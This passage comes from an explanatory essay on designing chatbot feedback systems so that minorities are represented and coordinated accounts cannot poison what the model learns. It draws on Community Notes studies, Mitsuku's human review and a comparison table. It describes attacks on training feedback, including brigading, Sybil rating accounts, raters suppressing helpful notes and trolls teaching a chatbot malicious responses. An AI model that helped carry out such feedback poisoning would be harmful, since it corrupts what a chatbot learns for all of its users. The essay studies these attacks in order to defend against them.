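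*Birdwatch* (2022), titled after the system's original name, used a survey to show that this method was better than one without the bridging rule at picking notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. But agreement is hard to get. *Gaming Consensus*, by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), reports that 88% of 1.85 million notes were still waiting for more ratings by January 2025. A chatbot that learned only from bridging approval would get little guidance on the subjects that divide its users most.

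A minority whose view nobody else shares can't get that view approved. It can at most block something, and only if the system models it as one of the opposing sides. If dialect speakers divide politically like everyone else, about 90% of raters on each side will like the grammar correction, and the system will count this as broad agreement. The dialect speakers' 100 objections slightly lower the correction's score, $i_n$, but the system can't represent that they come from one group.

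Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence of this weakness. When they added a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, the model better predicted ratings it hadn't seen. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political division, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. With one scale, the model treats notes that are divisive on the second scale simply as less helpful. Some may really be less helpful, so the gap doesn't measure how many good notes X missed.

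In small language communities, the problem is a shortage of raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure was 11.68%. Recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

Rewarding raters for agreement can also make a minority less visible. In September 2022, Twitter began to score contributors by whether their ratings matched the final decision on a note, and new contributors needed a good score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Twitter changed owners in October 2022, which could also have affected who took part and how they rated.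 Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers did, which fits the explanation that people adapted to the scoring rule but doesn't prove it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's generosity and the rater's viewpoint, then measures how much the person's ratings vary around the predictions. A person with a variance of 0.05 gets four times the weight of a person with a variance of 0.2. Someone who always objects to notes from one side can keep full influence, because the method predicts those objections. It predicted new ratings better than X's method did, but like other tests of consistency, it wouldn't exclude a script that rates consistently.

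Coordinated accounts can also make support look more diverse than it is. Selvam and colleagues estimate that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the approval threshold. They tested only the core formula, not X's other defences. Several of them work on Community Notes for xAI, and they report that X has since added protections against this attack.

Attackers can also try to block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public algorithm on simulated ratings. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. When each rater judged only some notes, in a realistic pattern, it missed over 40%, even though all the raters were honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, it published none of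 the helpful notes. The system normally removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but these raters had already shifted the decisions to match their ratings.

Selection methods can guarantee a minority some representation when there are several places to fill. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tested whether a set of eight comments left out any large group. A group was left out if it had at least an eighth of the participants and they all approved of the same comment, but none of them approved of any of the eight. For one discussion question, the set with the most approval across groups failed this test. A method that guaranteed representation reduced the approval score by only about 5%. A chatbot could do something similar when it lists several opinions, but not when it has to choose one spelling or one tone.

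Users must trust X to choose a formula that captures the disagreements that matter, but they can check its choice because X publishes the code and the ratings. Researchers found these faults by using that published material. Chatbot developers don't publish the ratings they collect through their rating buttons or the code that processes them.

### Personalisation

A developer can also let each rating change only the rater's own assistant. The Community Notes formula can be used for this because it comes from recommender systems. As Andreou and Sirivianos explain, a recommender uses the term $f_u f_n$ to find what suits each user, while bridging identifies agreement between users with different views.

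Suppose correcting "needs washed" has $i_n=0.1$ and $f_n=0.8$, while leaving it alone has $i_n=0$ and $f_n=-0.8$. For a dialect speaker with $f_u=-0.5$, the terms $i_n + f_u f_n$ predict −0.3 for correcting the phrase and 0.4 for leaving it alone. For a user with $f_u=0.1$, they predict 0.18 and −0.08. The assistant would therefore leave the phrase alone for the first user and correct it for the second.

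This solves much of the grammar problem. Dialect speakers get the answers they want without outvoting anyone, and the seller can spoil only the assistants on the seller's own accounts. It protects against both brigades and Sybil accounts, as long as no rating affects other people.

That condition is hard to meet if the assistant has to learn from clicks. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, a typical user would take about 10,000 messages to give ten hearts. Recommenders learn faster because they use other people's ratings to work out what each item is like, but this again lets attackers use their ratings to influence what other users get. Direct settings, such as OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm, avoid the problem because users state their preferences themselves, but they don't help people who never open the settings menu.

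The developer must also choose a default for new users and those who never rate answers. If it bases this default on other people's ratings, it must again decide whose ratings should count. Some answers shouldn't vary with taste, such as the safe dose of a drug. Others affect people who have no say in the ratings, such as a pupil whose teacher uses a chatbot to mark essays.

Personalisation can also harm the user it is meant to please, as happened to the vulnerable 2% in the experiments with simulated users. A strictly personal system would make such cases even harder for others to notice. Users have to trust the developer to protect their profiles and to refuse some of their requests.

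### Human review before training

Mitsuku, the chatbot that 4chan trolls failed to corrupt, had both a personal memory and a shared memory that a human supervisor controlled. Pandorabots told Quartz that its bots could remember details within a single conversation. The company credits its safeguards with defeating the trolls, which is plausible because a user's message couldn't change the shared memory by itself.

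Under a similar design for ratings, a cluster of thumbs-down would alert a reviewer to a problem, and the reviewer would decide what, if anything, the model should learn. The reviewer would judge the proposed change, for example by checking the phrase "needs washed" against dialect surveys, and wouldn't need to know who the raters are.

Reviewing ratings takes a lot of work. According to Experience Magazine's *When users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020), around 30% of what users sent to Mitsuku contained abuse, swearing or sex talk. At Meta AI's rate, a chatbot that sends 100 million messages a day would receive 100,000 hearts. Spending 30 seconds on each would take about 830 hours a day, or roughly 100 people working full time. A large company could afford that, and grouping similar ratings would reduce the work considerably. But a small minority may not produce enough ratings to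 form a group that anyone reviews.

Users could share the work of detecting malicious feedback. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) describes a platform where people taught a chatbot new responses and collectively detected malicious users. The platform then used what the malicious users had taught to guard against later ones. This gives the public more control than review by company staff does, but hostile users can report harmless answers as offensive. Even a few who persisted could make the chatbot forget much of what others had taught it.

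Relying on reviewers also brings back the problem of the reference standard, because they may reject complaints they don't understand. For example, a hearing reviewer might reject a complaint about a remark that deaf users find demeaning. A developer could reduce this risk by sending complaints to reviewers who know the subject and publishing the reasons for its decisions.

People should be able to appeal when a developer discounts their ratings, but they have to know about it first, and telling them would help attackers learn what the filter catches. As a compromise, the developer could tell people that their ratings count for less without revealing the exact rule, and let them answer a few test questions or explain their ratings to a person. A developer that detaches ratings from accounts, as Anthropic does, couldn't notify anyone. Such appeals are a proposal, and a trial would need to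 measure how many honest users and how many attackers regain full weight for their ratings.

### The 900 and the 100 under each design

The table applies each design to both versions of the grammar example, in which the correct scores are 0.8 and 1.

| Design | The 100 are dialect speakers | The 100 belong to one seller | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, for comparison | 0.8 | 0.8 | Attacks worked on a small model in the laboratory |
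| Capped average | 0.8 | 0.8 | Proofs, and simulations of a method that uses it |
| Capped median | 1 | 1 | Proofs, and simulations of a method that uses it |
| Pessimistic median | 1 | 1 | Proofs |
| Personhood credentials | 0.8 if everyone has one | 0.998, or 0.8 if the seller hires 100 people | Proposal |
| Jury with three of 12 seats for dialect speakers | 0.5 | 0.83, or 0.5 if the accounts pass as dialect speakers | Research system |
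| Randomly invited panel | About 0.8 if a tenth of users speak the dialect | About 1 if the chatbot has many users | Proposal for ratings; companies have used panels for rules |
| Score from the worst-served group | −1 | 0.8, or −1 if the accounts pass as a group | Research methods |
| Agreement across political sides | Approves the correction | Approves the correction | Years of public use for fact-checking notes |
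| Personalisation | Changes the dialect speakers' assistants | Changes only the seller's assistants | Simulated users reveal a risk |
| Human review | Stops calling the phrase a mistake | Stops calling the phrase a mistake | Mitsuku, by the company's own account |

The caps, the medians and the agreement rule give the same result in both cases because they use only ratings, which the seller can copy. Credentials and random invitation can give the right score in both cases because they add information, such as whether the accounts belong to different people or what share of all users objects. Personalisation avoids the need for a common score. Human review also gives the same answer in both cases, which is correct here because whether people say "needs washed" doesn't depend on who complained.

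If the seller hires 100 real people, credentials no longer help. A random panel still helps, because the seller can't choose who is invited. But a panel of 1,000 can judge only a limited number of answers. Open ratings could help choose which ones by showing where users are unhappy, and the panel could then measure how widely others share their complaints. An attacker could still waste the panel's time with false complaints, but couldn't decide its verdict.
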